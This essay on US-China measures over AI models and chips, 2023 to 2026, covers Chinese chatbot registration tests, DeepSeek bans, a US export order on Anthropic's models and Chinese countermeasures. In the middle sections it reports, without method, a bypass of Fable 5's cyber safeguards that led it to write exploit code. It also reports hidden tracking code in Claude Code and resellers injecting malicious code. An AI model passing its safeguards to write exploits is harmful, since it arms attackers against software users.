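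Lutnick and Nvidia had both been drawn to a compromise of selling China chips good enough to keep its developers on American technology but too weak to let China catch up. This depended on China's willingness to buy, and after August 2025 Beijing let its companies have only the American chips it could not yet replace.

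## Chatbots across closed borders, 2023 to May 2026

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, and its American rival Anthropic has never offered its chatbot Claude there. China requires public chatbots to be registered with regulators, and no leading American chatbot has been. The two companies also choose not to serve Chinese customers, and either barrier alone would keep their chatbots out. When governments began restricting the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, Beijing therefore had no American chatbot on its market to ban in return.

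### What registration in China requires

The companies' restrictions came first. OpenAI left China off its list of supported countries when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In February 2023 Chinese regulators reportedly told Tencent and Ant Group not to give their users access to ChatGPT. On 10 July the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other regulators issued general rules for chatbots and similar services offered to the mainland public, according to the US Library of Congress's *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023). The rules took effect on 15 August and do not apply to companies that use a model only for their own work.

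The algorithm filing and security assessment are compulsory only for chatbots that could influence public opinion, but regulators put almost any general-purpose chatbot in this category. The developer runs its own tests on the model and submits the results to the provincial regulator, which forwards the application to Beijing.

According to the translator's note to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in February 2024, in a document that later became the basis for a national standard. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The first category of unacceptable answers covers breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or harming the country's image.

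Another test uses at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and it must refuse 95 per cent of those it is asked. A developer could pass this test by making the chatbot refuse anything political, so the committee added 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these. To pass both tests, a chatbot has to discuss Chinese politics in a way that officials accept.

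The Chinese word for this registration, *bei'an*, usually means putting something on file. In practice the registration works as a licence, because a company cannot open its chatbot to the public until the regulator has finished the process, and the regulator can refuse by not finishing. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, and no leading American chatbot was among them. The 2024 document also told developers who build on someone else's model to use a registered one, which closed an obvious loophole. Apple, which connects iPhones to ChatGPT in other countries, chose Alibaba's models for iPhones sold in China. Regulators can order technical measures, such as blocking, against services abroad that break the rules.

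Chinese developers have to pass the same tests, but a foreign company also needs a telecom licence to run an online service, and China generally grants these only to local companies that are at most half foreign-owned. The foreign company would also have to train its model to meet Chinese political standards, which would embarrass it at home. OpenAI never applied, so nobody knows whether regulators would have turned it down.

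### OpenAI and Anthropic exclude China

Chinese users got around OpenAI's exclusion from the start. They reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks or third-party apps, and developers sent requests to OpenAI's application programming interface (API) through servers abroad, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers*. The API lets other companies' software send questions to the model and receive answers.

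In June 2024 OpenAI warned developers that it would block API traffic from unsupported countries starting on 9 July. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) lists China, North Korea, Iran and Russia among them. OpenAI described this as enforcement of an existing policy, and no American law required it. Microsoft, its main backer, continued to sell OpenAI's models to business customers in China through its cloud service.

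The Chinese government did not need to respond, because Chinese companies benefited. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Alibaba and Zhipu AI, a developer backed by Tencent, posted notices urging OpenAI's customers to switch to them. OpenAI, an American company, had given Chinese developers some of the protection that a government ban would have.

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on customers based in China to companies anywhere that were more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries it does not serve. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company could no longer use Claude. According to The Decoder, Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments could force such firms to share data and work with intelligence agencies. It also feared that they would use Claude for military work, or to train competing models on its answers, a technique called distillation.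 An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

Giving up that much money voluntarily suggests that Anthropic's motive was not commercial, or not only commercial. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly argued for technological sanctions on China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). But the restriction was still the company's decision, so China could not ask the US government to withdraw it.

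China has a penalty designed for this situation, the Unreliable Entity List, but its Ministry of Commerce is not known to have listed OpenAI or Anthropic over these decisions. A listing can bar a company from trading with China or investing there, which is little threat to a company that already refuses to do business there.

### Italy suspends ChatGPT, then DeepSeek

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, became the first Western government body to block a leading chatbot. Acting under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it ordered the American company OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to explain itself. OpenAI blocked Italian users and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

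Two weeks later, Garante's *ChatGPT* set out the conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to tell users how it handled their data and ask their age when they signed up. It could no longer claim that its contract with users entitled it to train models on their conversations, and had to rely instead on their consent or on a "legitimate interest", which users could object to. OpenAI made enough changes for the Garante to let ChatGPT return on 28 April, four weeks after the order. The Garante later fined the company €15 million for the original breaches, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026, on what PPC Land (2026) describes as a single procedural point.

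DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within days its app was the most downloaded on the American iPhone store. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the company what data it collected and whether it stored them in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, that it had withdrawn its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante found that the website still worked and registered users could still log in. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

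The order, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), overlaps heavily with the complaints against OpenAI. The Garante found that DeepSeek had given users too little information, and only in English, had not stated a legal basis for each use of their data, and had not appointed a representative in the EU. It also found that storing data in China breached the GDPR's security requirements, a finding with no equivalent in the ChatGPT case.

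Italy therefore treated OpenAI and DeepSeek much alike. If anything, it was harsher with OpenAI, the American company, because it questioned DeepSeek before acting but OpenAI only afterwards. The outcomes differed in large part because OpenAI negotiated, while DeepSeek denied that the law covered it.

But this may not explain why the ban lasted. Christakis and Raj's study of the regulatory response, *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), found the ban still in force a year later, although DeepSeek had rewritten its privacy policy for European users in February 2025 and appointed an EU representative in May. A company can fix a missing notice in a few weeks, but it cannot so easily move its servers out of China or change what Chinese law lets the authorities demand. A neutral rule can therefore burden companies from one country more than others, even if nobody intended it to.

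The legal argument about China is also less settled than regulators implied. Berlin's data-protection commissioner said that DeepSeek was unlawfully transferring data to China, and in June 2025 asked Apple and Google to consider removing its app in Germany. Neither company removed it. Christakis and Raj object that, under the European regulators' own guidelines, a company outside the EU that collects data directly from users is not legally making a "transfer". They think Berlin relied on the wrong part of the GDPR, but that DeepSeek probably broke other parts.

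### South Korea's ten-week suspension

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) handled DeepSeek under the same kind of law and reached a settlement. It sent DeepSeek questions on 31 January 2025 and discovered that the company was passing users' prompts to a subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek appointed a local agent on 10 February and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. On the commission's advice, it withdrew its app from Korean app stores on 15 February, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025). Existing users could keep using the app. One estimate put DeepSeek's Korean smartphone users at 1.2 million in late January, second only to ChatGPT's (Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025)).

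Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek published a Korean privacy policy, let users opt out of having their data used for training and added an age check. Officials had not yet confirmed that the ByteDance subsidiary had deleted the prompts (Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*). The commission had conducted similar reviews of six large AI services the year before, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

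The British and German broadcasting cases showed that a ban can be hard to trade away when its legal ground is something other than reciprocity. Chatbot suspensions under data-protection law were easier to end, because the company could end them by complying. OpenAI did so in Italy and DeepSeek did so in South Korea, and neither Washington nor Beijing had to offer anything in return.

### Bans on government devices

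Other officials acted against DeepSeek alone and set no conditions that it could meet.

| Restriction | Stated ground | How the company could end it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, March 2023 | Data protection | Meet published conditions | Lifted after four weeks |
| Italy, DeepSeek, January 2025 | Data protection | Comply with the GDPR, including on data stored in China | In force a year later |
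| South Korea, new DeepSeek downloads, February 2025 | Data protection | Meet the regulator's recommendations | Lifted after ten weeks |
| Taiwan, DeepSeek in government agencies, from 31 January 2025 | Information security | No stated way | No known withdrawal |
| Australia, DeepSeek on government devices, 4 February 2025 | Security risk | No stated way | No known withdrawal |
| US states, DeepSeek on state devices, from 31 January 2025 | Data collection and Chinese state influence | No stated way | No known withdrawal |

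On 31 January 2025, Taiwan's digital ministry told agencies not to use DeepSeek, and three days later Premier Cho Jung-tai banned it across government. According to the Taipei Times (2025), public universities and research institutes could still use it with approval. Texas banned DeepSeek on state devices at about the same time.

In Australia, Stephanie Foster, the head of the Department of Home Affairs, ordered government bodies to remove DeepSeek because it posed "an unacceptable level of security risk" (quoted in Dawn, *Australia bans DeepSeek AI on govt devices*, 2025). Western Australia gave its own agencies similar instructions and specified that they did not apply to other AI products (WA Government, 2025). The federal government's next such direction, on 21 February, ordered the removal of software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. Officials in both cases were evidently worried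 about the supplier's home government.

Virginia gave the most specific justification. Governor Glenn Youngkin's executive order of 11 February cited research that DeepSeek's app contained code capable of sending login details to China Mobile, a state-owned company barred from operating in the United States. Other states banned DeepSeek along with unrelated Chinese products. Christakis and Raj record that Arkansas, for example, included the social apps RedNote and Lemon8. An order that covers a chatbot and social apps because they are all Chinese targets a country, whatever the merits of the security case.

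On 29 January India's finance ministry told staff to avoid AI tools, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, on office computers because they could leak confidential documents. The rule was neutral, treating American and Chinese services alike. A minister meanwhile suggested hosting DeepSeek's model on Indian servers. DeepSeek publishes its models' trained parameters, so anyone can run them without sending data to China.

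None of these governments is known to have justified its ban by China's exclusion of ChatGPT, and Taiwan and Australia had no major chatbot of their own for China to exclude. DeepSeek's sudden popularity explains the timing well enough, and some governments probably acted faster because they were imitating others. South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek two days after Australia did, and Belgium, the Czech Republic and others followed. In the United States, a bill introduced on 7 February 2025 to remove DeepSeek from all federal agencies' devices had still not passed in late January 2026, according to Christakis and Raj.

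### Beijing's response

Italy, Taiwan, Texas and Australia restricted DeepSeek during China's Lunar New Year holiday, when the foreign ministry holds no daily briefings. On 6 February 2025, after South Korean ministries had also blocked it, the ministry's spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China had never required companies to collect or store data illegally and never would. He objected to governments stretching the idea of national security and politicising technology, and promised to defend Chinese companies' rights. After South Korea suspended downloads later that month, he said more mildly that Beijing expected Chinese companies abroad to obey local law.

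China is not known to have gone beyond protest over any of these restrictions, or to have invoked the reciprocity clause in its Data Security Law. It opened an antitrust investigation into Google on 4 February, the day of Australia's order, but in response to a new American tariff that had taken effect that day. Its contacts with South Korea were cooperative. The South Korean government had asked for DeepSeek's help through diplomatic channels, and in May the PIPC met Chinese officials to call for safe handling of personal data.

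China could hardly retaliate in kind against governments that banned DeepSeek. ChatGPT and Claude had never entered its market, and its own procurement already favoured domestic software. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player that already restricts has no harsher move left in the same game, and China had been restricting since before DeepSeek became famous. The governments that banned DeepSeek also lacked one ordinary reason for restraint, because they did not fear losing Chinese customers for their own chatbots.

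China could still have retaliated in another sector, as it had with Ericsson and with Australia. It restricted Australian wine, barley and lobsters from 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of the coronavirus. The last of those restrictions had ended only weeks before Australia banned DeepSeek from civil servants' phones, and reviving them over that ban would have made little sense when the two countries had just repaired their relationship.

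The bans also did DeepSeek little harm. Christakis and Raj report that its worldwide downloads rose 960 per cent in the nine months after R1's release, and cite Microsoft estimates that it had 43 per cent of the market in Russia and between 11 and 18 per cent in African countries. They conclude that Western regulators kept its share low in their own markets but could not slow its growth elsewhere. European action against DeepSeek, they add, mostly helped American chatbots, which already dominated the European market. Beijing may have resented that, but DeepSeek earned little in the markets that restricted it and its losses there were small, which made them a poor reason to start a trade dispute.

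## The US order on Claude models and China's response, June to August 2026

Until June 2026, American companies, rather than the American government, kept the leading American chatbots from Chinese users. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered one of those companies, Anthropic, to stop every foreign national from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide. The department withdrew the order eighteen days later. Around the same time, Chinese officials discussed limiting foreign access to China's best models, and Alibaba barred its staff from using Anthropic's coding tool. China was already tightening its hold on its AI industry before June, and Alibaba had a separate grievance against Anthropic, so these moves may not have been retaliation, although they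 look like it.

### A licence for every foreign user

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anyone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would in effect have Mythos, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

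Stanciuc reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026) that a well-known figure claimed on X on 10 June to have defeated the safeguards. Anthropic traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had also found a way past the safeguards. In the Amazon tests, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

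The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company "must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before any export of the two models, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times (2026), which reprinted Bloomberg's account. But he cited laws meant to keep civilian technology from an adversary's military intelligence services.

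The order was what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The order applied inside the United States because of the rule on deemed exports. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residence, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. American citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. An Indian engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's offices therefore could not access Fable 5 unless the department granted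 a licence, just as if the company were sending the model to India.

Foreigners can also reach a model without logging in to it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, pointed out that many companies build models into their sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents. A foreign employee or contractor might use Fable 5 through one of these without knowing it. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, shutting everyone out was the only sure way to comply. Its older models stayed available.

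### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Stanciuc describes the order as the first US export control aimed at specific AI models. The abandoned rule of January 2025 would have covered trained parameters, which someone can copy and carry abroad. Fable 5 users send questions over the internet and receive answers, while the parameters stay on the servers that run the model.

The Commerce Department's past practice contradicted its position. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

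The Harvard essay considers an argument the department could make, that giving access to a model amounts to handing over the technology because rivals can distill it by training a copy on its answers. The essay counters that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

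The scope of the order was also difficult to justify. One of the provisions Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave that concern a factual basis, but knew of no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreigner in the world. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. A week later the order was no longer in force.

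### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic complied but objected. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said the evidence it had received was verbal and concerned one narrow bypass, which had turned up minor flaws that were already known. It argued that no developer can make a model resist every such attempt, and that recalling models on these grounds would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

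Anthropic then tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all find them. Every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check. If the result is right, the bypass gave Chinese users nothing they couldn't already get from a Chinese model.

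The government did not have those tests on 12 June. It had a report that safeguards had failed on a model with unusual hacking abilities, three days after the public got access to it. If officials had waited two weeks and a worse bypass had appeared, they could not have undone the damage. This is a reasonable argument for pausing the model but a weak one for restricting only foreigners, because an American criminal could have used the bypass just as well. Commerce restricted access by nationality because export control was the law it had available.

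### How the order ended

*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected that the ban was holding up legitimate defensive work. In an 18 June letter to the department, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress said its action raised important questions about American competitiveness.

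On 26 June Lutnick dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He left Fable 5 restricted, so for a few days selected American operators of critical infrastructure could use Mythos 5 while nobody could use Fable 5, which had more safeguards. On 30 June he ended the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

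To get the licence requirement lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Baran, Anthropic also committed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases future models. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed. Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks had gone into ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

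The order therefore ended much as Italy's suspension of ChatGPT had, with a company changing its product to satisfy a regulator. Lutnick's terms concerned only Anthropic and the US government and had nothing to do with foreign retaliation.

### How little the order took from China

The June order hardly changed China's payoff in the repeated game, so it gave China less to retaliate against than it gave most other countries. Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China and companies anywhere that were majority-owned by Chinese firms. The order added Chinese nationals living in other countries, and it briefly cut off people in China who had got round Anthropic's restrictions. Canada, Britain and Germany lost a service that their residents could lawfully use.

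The dates of the Chinese measures also spread well beyond the eighteen days of the order.

| Chinese measure | Date in 2026 | Timing against the US order | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on OpenClaw, an AI agent program, at state banks and agencies | March | Three months before | Security risks |
| Order to Meta to undo its purchase of the start-up Manus | April | Two months before | Keeping Chinese AI in China |
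| Travel limits on leading AI staff at private companies | Reported 26 May | Over two weeks before | Protecting Chinese technology |
| State security warning about resellers of foreign models | 8 June | Four days before | Data theft and malicious code |
| MOFCOM talks on limiting foreign access to Chinese models | Between early June and early July | May have begun before or after it | None given officially |
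| Alibaba's ban on Claude Code | Notice 2 July, in force 10 July | Two days after it ended | Back-door risks |
| Vulnerability warning about Claude Code | 8 July | Eight days after it ended | Back-door risks |

### Limiting access to Chinese models

*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, said that officials from MOFCOM and the state planning agency had held talks on exporting models with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, "over the past month". Two of Reuters' three sources said the participants discussed limits on the most advanced models, whether closed or released with their trained parameters. One said that officials also talked about making the theft or leaking of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and about restricting who can fund Chinese AI start-ups.

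Reuters published its report on 7 July, so a month earlier means about 7 June, five days before Lutnick's letter, but that wording is too loose to settle which came first. The measures on the agenda, restricting investors and punishing leaks, would make no sense as a penalty for the American order, but they fit what Beijing had been doing all spring. It had ordered Meta to give up its $2 billion purchase of Manus. It had begun requiring leading AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). In early June it tightened its control of overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data. Models were an obvious next subject for officials who had already covered the companies and the researchers.

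At a round table in May, before the order, Chinese legal experts proposed that developers should only have to register basic open-source tools, and that regulators should review more advanced ones for security. The most sensitive models should be kept unpublished or inside China, they proposed. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary.

The best evidence for a link with the American order comes from two Reuters sources, who said Chinese officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos to exploit weaknesses in Chinese software. The order and its partial lifting probably increased that worry, because the US government was now deciding which organisations could have the model, and those it approved on 26 June were American. But officials were afraid of what Mythos can do, and would have been without any order. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese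 security company 360, concluded that China needed its own Mythos, but keeping Chinese models at home would not provide one.

A Chinese export limit on AI models would appear to be retaliation in kind for the American one. It would raise costs for the many foreign businesses that have turned to Chinese models because they are cheap. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comes close to the leading American models at a fraction of the price. But some American experts already wanted Washington to regulate the use of Chinese models, and they would hardly see the limit as a punishment. It would hurt Alibaba and Z.ai, which have spent more than a year winning foreign users.

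China also could not cut off access to already published open-weight models as the US order did with Fable 5 in June. Anthropic could turn Fable 5 off within hours because the model ran on servers it controlled, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it. Two of the sources told Reuters that any limits might apply only to future models, which is about as much as a government can enforce.

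### Alibaba and Claude Code

Anthropic did not allow Chinese programmers to use Claude Code, its coding tool, but they were using it heavily. ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026) quotes the writer Afra Wang, who met a few dozen AI developers in and around Hangzhou and Shanghai in January and found none using Chinese coding tools. Alibaba had encouraged its staff to use both foreign and domestic tools, according to Guo Tao, an AI expert quoted in Yicai Global's *Alibaba Is Said to Ban Staff From Using Claude Code*.

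In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, Fortune (2026) reported. On 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department's order, it made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two US senators. The alleged campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and involved 28.8 million exchanges over almost 25,000 accounts, according to The Standard (2026). That averages about 26 exchanges per account a day, no more than a busy programmer might make, which helps explain why Anthropic wanted other ways to spot such accounts.

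One of those ways became public at the end of June, when security researchers found hidden code in Claude Code. The code checked the user's time zone and looked for signs of a proxy connection, and it put subtle markers into the prompts sent to Anthropic's servers. An Anthropic employee confirmed on 30 June that the company had launched this experiment in March to stop unauthorised resellers and distillation, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026).

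Two days later, Alibaba told staff in an internal notice that they could not use Claude Code at work from 10 July. The notice, quoted in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026), said the tool was "recently discovered to carry back-door risks". Alibaba owns the *South China Morning Post*, which published Shen's article, but Reuters' source and an insider quoted in Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026) also confirmed the ban. Alibaba told its programmers to use its own tool, Qoder.

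The hidden code explains this ban far better than the Commerce Department's order does. Alibaba cited the code, and the notice came within days of its discovery. The order had ended by then and had never covered Claude Code, only two of the models available through it. Anthropic's accusation probably mattered too. Guo thought Alibaba feared that its research data would leak and that Anthropic could trace what Alibaba's staff did, a sensible worry for a company just accused of distillation. The ban also stood to benefit Qoder, Alibaba's rival product, but most companies would drop a programming tool that secretly reported on its users even if they had no rival product to promote.

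If Alibaba's ban on Claude Code was retaliation, it was by one company against another. The two bans reinforce each other, since Alibaba was in effect enforcing Anthropic's own ban on Chinese-owned companies by keeping its staff off Claude Code. China's National Vulnerability Database issued its own warning about Claude Code on 8 July, according to ChinAI, which gave other Chinese companies an official reason to follow Alibaba.

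### The trade in resold access

Many Chinese users reach Claude and ChatGPT through relay services, which resell access to foreign models. According to China Newsweek's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* ("Is this easy-money business about to dry up?", 2026), relay operators buy or register subscription accounts in bulk and set up a server abroad. The server passes questions from customers in China to the model through one of the pooled accounts and returns the answers. One operator said that a person could start with free software and 2,000 to 5,000 yuan, roughly $300 to $700.

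Some services can charge a tenth of the official price or less because they resell free trial credits, swap in a weaker model without telling the customer, or sell customers' conversations. A Shanghai lawyer told the magazine that operators package whole records of programming sessions and sell them to AI developers as training data. A developer can use these records for distillation without opening fraudulent accounts itself. Researchers who tested over 400 services found nine that put malicious code into their answers.

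The Ministry of State Security warned the public about relay services on 8 June, as Jiang reported in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (2026). It raised much the same complaints as the researchers and added that many operators lacked the proper licences. A Shanghai operator had announced in May that he was closing his service because police had detained him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models. He was out on bail and expected a conviction. His detention must have begun by late April, at least six weeks before the American order.

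China's measures against the resellers came before the US order, so they cannot have been retaliation for it. They also did not hurt American companies, which were themselves trying to shut the resellers down. The lawyer said Chinese courts may treat bypassing a foreign platform's access checks as intrusion into a computer system. If so, Chinese criminal law protects the controls that OpenAI and Anthropic use to keep Chinese customers out.

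### After the order ended

The Chinese measures did not ease when Lutnick withdrew the June order, which suggests they were not an answer to it. Alibaba's ban began nine days after Fable 5 returned. On 21 July MOFCOM was still considering export controls on AI models, chip technology and training data, according to the OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026). These plans are weaker evidence than a standing ban would be, because MOFCOM had not yet imposed anything it could withdraw. Chinese officials could also argue that the American order had not been fully lifted, since Lutnick had kept the power to restore it and only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.

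The US order more likely influenced China as an example to imitate than as a reason to retaliate. It showed that a government could treat an AI model as a strategic export and halt foreign access to it overnight, and it came from a country that had spent years criticising China's closed internet. Chinese officials who already wanted limits on Chinese models could now point to an American precedent. They had the idea before June, as the May round table makes clear, so at most the order made it easier to defend.

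## Bans, export registration and rented chips, August to December 2026

On 5 August 2026 China announced five measures against the United States and named the American acts that had provoked them. The measures covered drones, product testing and printers, but not AI models. Over the following months, the United States banned DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies and extended its chip controls to computing power rented abroad, and China drafted export controls on its own AI technology. These steps came close together, but it is much harder to show that one caused another.

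### The package of 5 August

Wu and Leung (2026) report in *‘No choice but to take necessary countermeasures’* that China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) named two American actions. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment, had banned imports of Chinese drones. The Department of Homeland Security had added 43 Chinese companies to a list of firms whose goods cannot enter the United States because of suspected forced labour in Xinjiang.

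The drone ban was already seven months old, and the FCC had since relaxed it for some models. The more recent provocation was probably the FCC's decision in late July to ban new foreign-made humanoid robots and power inverters. *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), from the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC, also lists FCC measures against foreign home routers and undersea cables. China seems to have responded to all these measures at once.

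| Chinese measure, 5 August | American act it most closely matches |
|---|---|
| Case-by-case review of exports to the US of drones, key parts and related technology | FCC ban on new Chinese drones |
| Ban on business in China by Compliance Testing LLC, which had worked with the FCC | FCC equipment bans |
| Ban on dealings with six other organisations, including Applied DNA Sciences and Human Rights in China | Forced-labour listing of 43 companies |
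| Suspension of factory inspections by US-based firms for China's compulsory product certification | FCC limits on Chinese testing laboratories |
| Security investigation into imported printing and copying equipment | FCC bans on foreign equipment on security grounds |

China hardly imports any American drones, so it could not ban them in return and restricted its own exports instead. This adds little to the American ban for finished drones, but American drone makers buy motors, batteries and other parts from China. According to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026), a law firm's summary, exporters of these parts can no longer use simplified licensing for the American market. The choice of the six organisations also fits what triggered it. Applied DNA Sciences, for example, sells tests that trace where cotton was grown, which importers use to check for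 cotton from Xinjiang.

The certification measure is more a nuisance than a barrier. Many electronic products need a Chinese safety mark to be sold in China, and inspectors revisit the factories that make them. American factories now have to bring in auditors based outside the United States.

The printer investigation is the most open-ended of the five. It covers imported office machines that print or copy and run system software developed abroad, and MOFCOM has 12 months to finish it. CMS says it is China's first national-security investigation into foreign trade. The ministry may consider how far China relies on foreign products, whether domestic makers could replace them, and how foreign governments' policies affect Chinese security. The last factor lets officials weigh American conduct, although the investigation is formally about printers. CISTEC warned that it could cover a wide range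 of machines. Japanese companies make many of them, so a dispute between China and the United States could harm Japan.

MOFCOM said it was acting with restraint, and its measures mostly support that claim. The FCC had closed the American market to whole categories of new Chinese products, while China imposed reviews, inspections and an inquiry, and cut off seven organisations. China's response was close to Axelrod's advice to answer with slightly less than one has received. The ministry also told Washington that it could end the exchange by scrapping its measures, and warned of further sanctions if it adopted new ones.

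Two weeks earlier, China had matched the European Union even more exactly. After the EU listed 14 Chinese and Hong Kong organisations, China put 14 EU organisations on its export-control list on 24 July, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities*.

### China's 2026 regulations

The August package drew on three laws. MOFCOM sanctioned the seven organisations under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, reviewed drone exports under the Export Control Law, and opened the printer inquiry under the Foreign Trade Law, whose revised version had taken effect in March. During 2026 the government also issued regulations that made such laws easier to apply to particular companies and people.

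The April regulations against the improper reach of foreign law let the Ministry of Justice forbid anyone to recognise, carry out or assist with a foreign measure. The ministry first used this power on 15 May, against an EU foreign subsidy investigation, and again on 19 August, over the EU's investigation of a Chinese e-commerce company's purchase of a German electronics retailer. CMS points out that the European Commission will decide the second case under EU law whatever Beijing orders. The company now faces EU demands for documents and a Chinese order not to assist the investigation.

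Chinese courts have also begun to make private parties pay for complying with foreign sanctions. In a case that the Supreme People's Court published in June, a Singaporean shipping company had refused to deliver goods worth 4.99 million yuan (about $700,000) because their Chinese sender was under foreign sanctions. The Shanghai Maritime Court ordered the company to compensate the buyer, although Singaporean law governed the contract. Companies can now owe damages when obeying one government means breaking another's law, a conflict Clifford Chance described in 2021.

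The regulations on entry and exit, published on 22 July and in force since 15 September, apply to individuals. Officials can refuse entry to foreigners on any of China's sanctions lists. They can also stop Chinese citizens from leaving for breaking technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. This second power has little to do with foreign sanctions, and it became more important in October, when China proposed extending those rules to much of its AI industry's best technology.

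### Distillation and the argument over a ban

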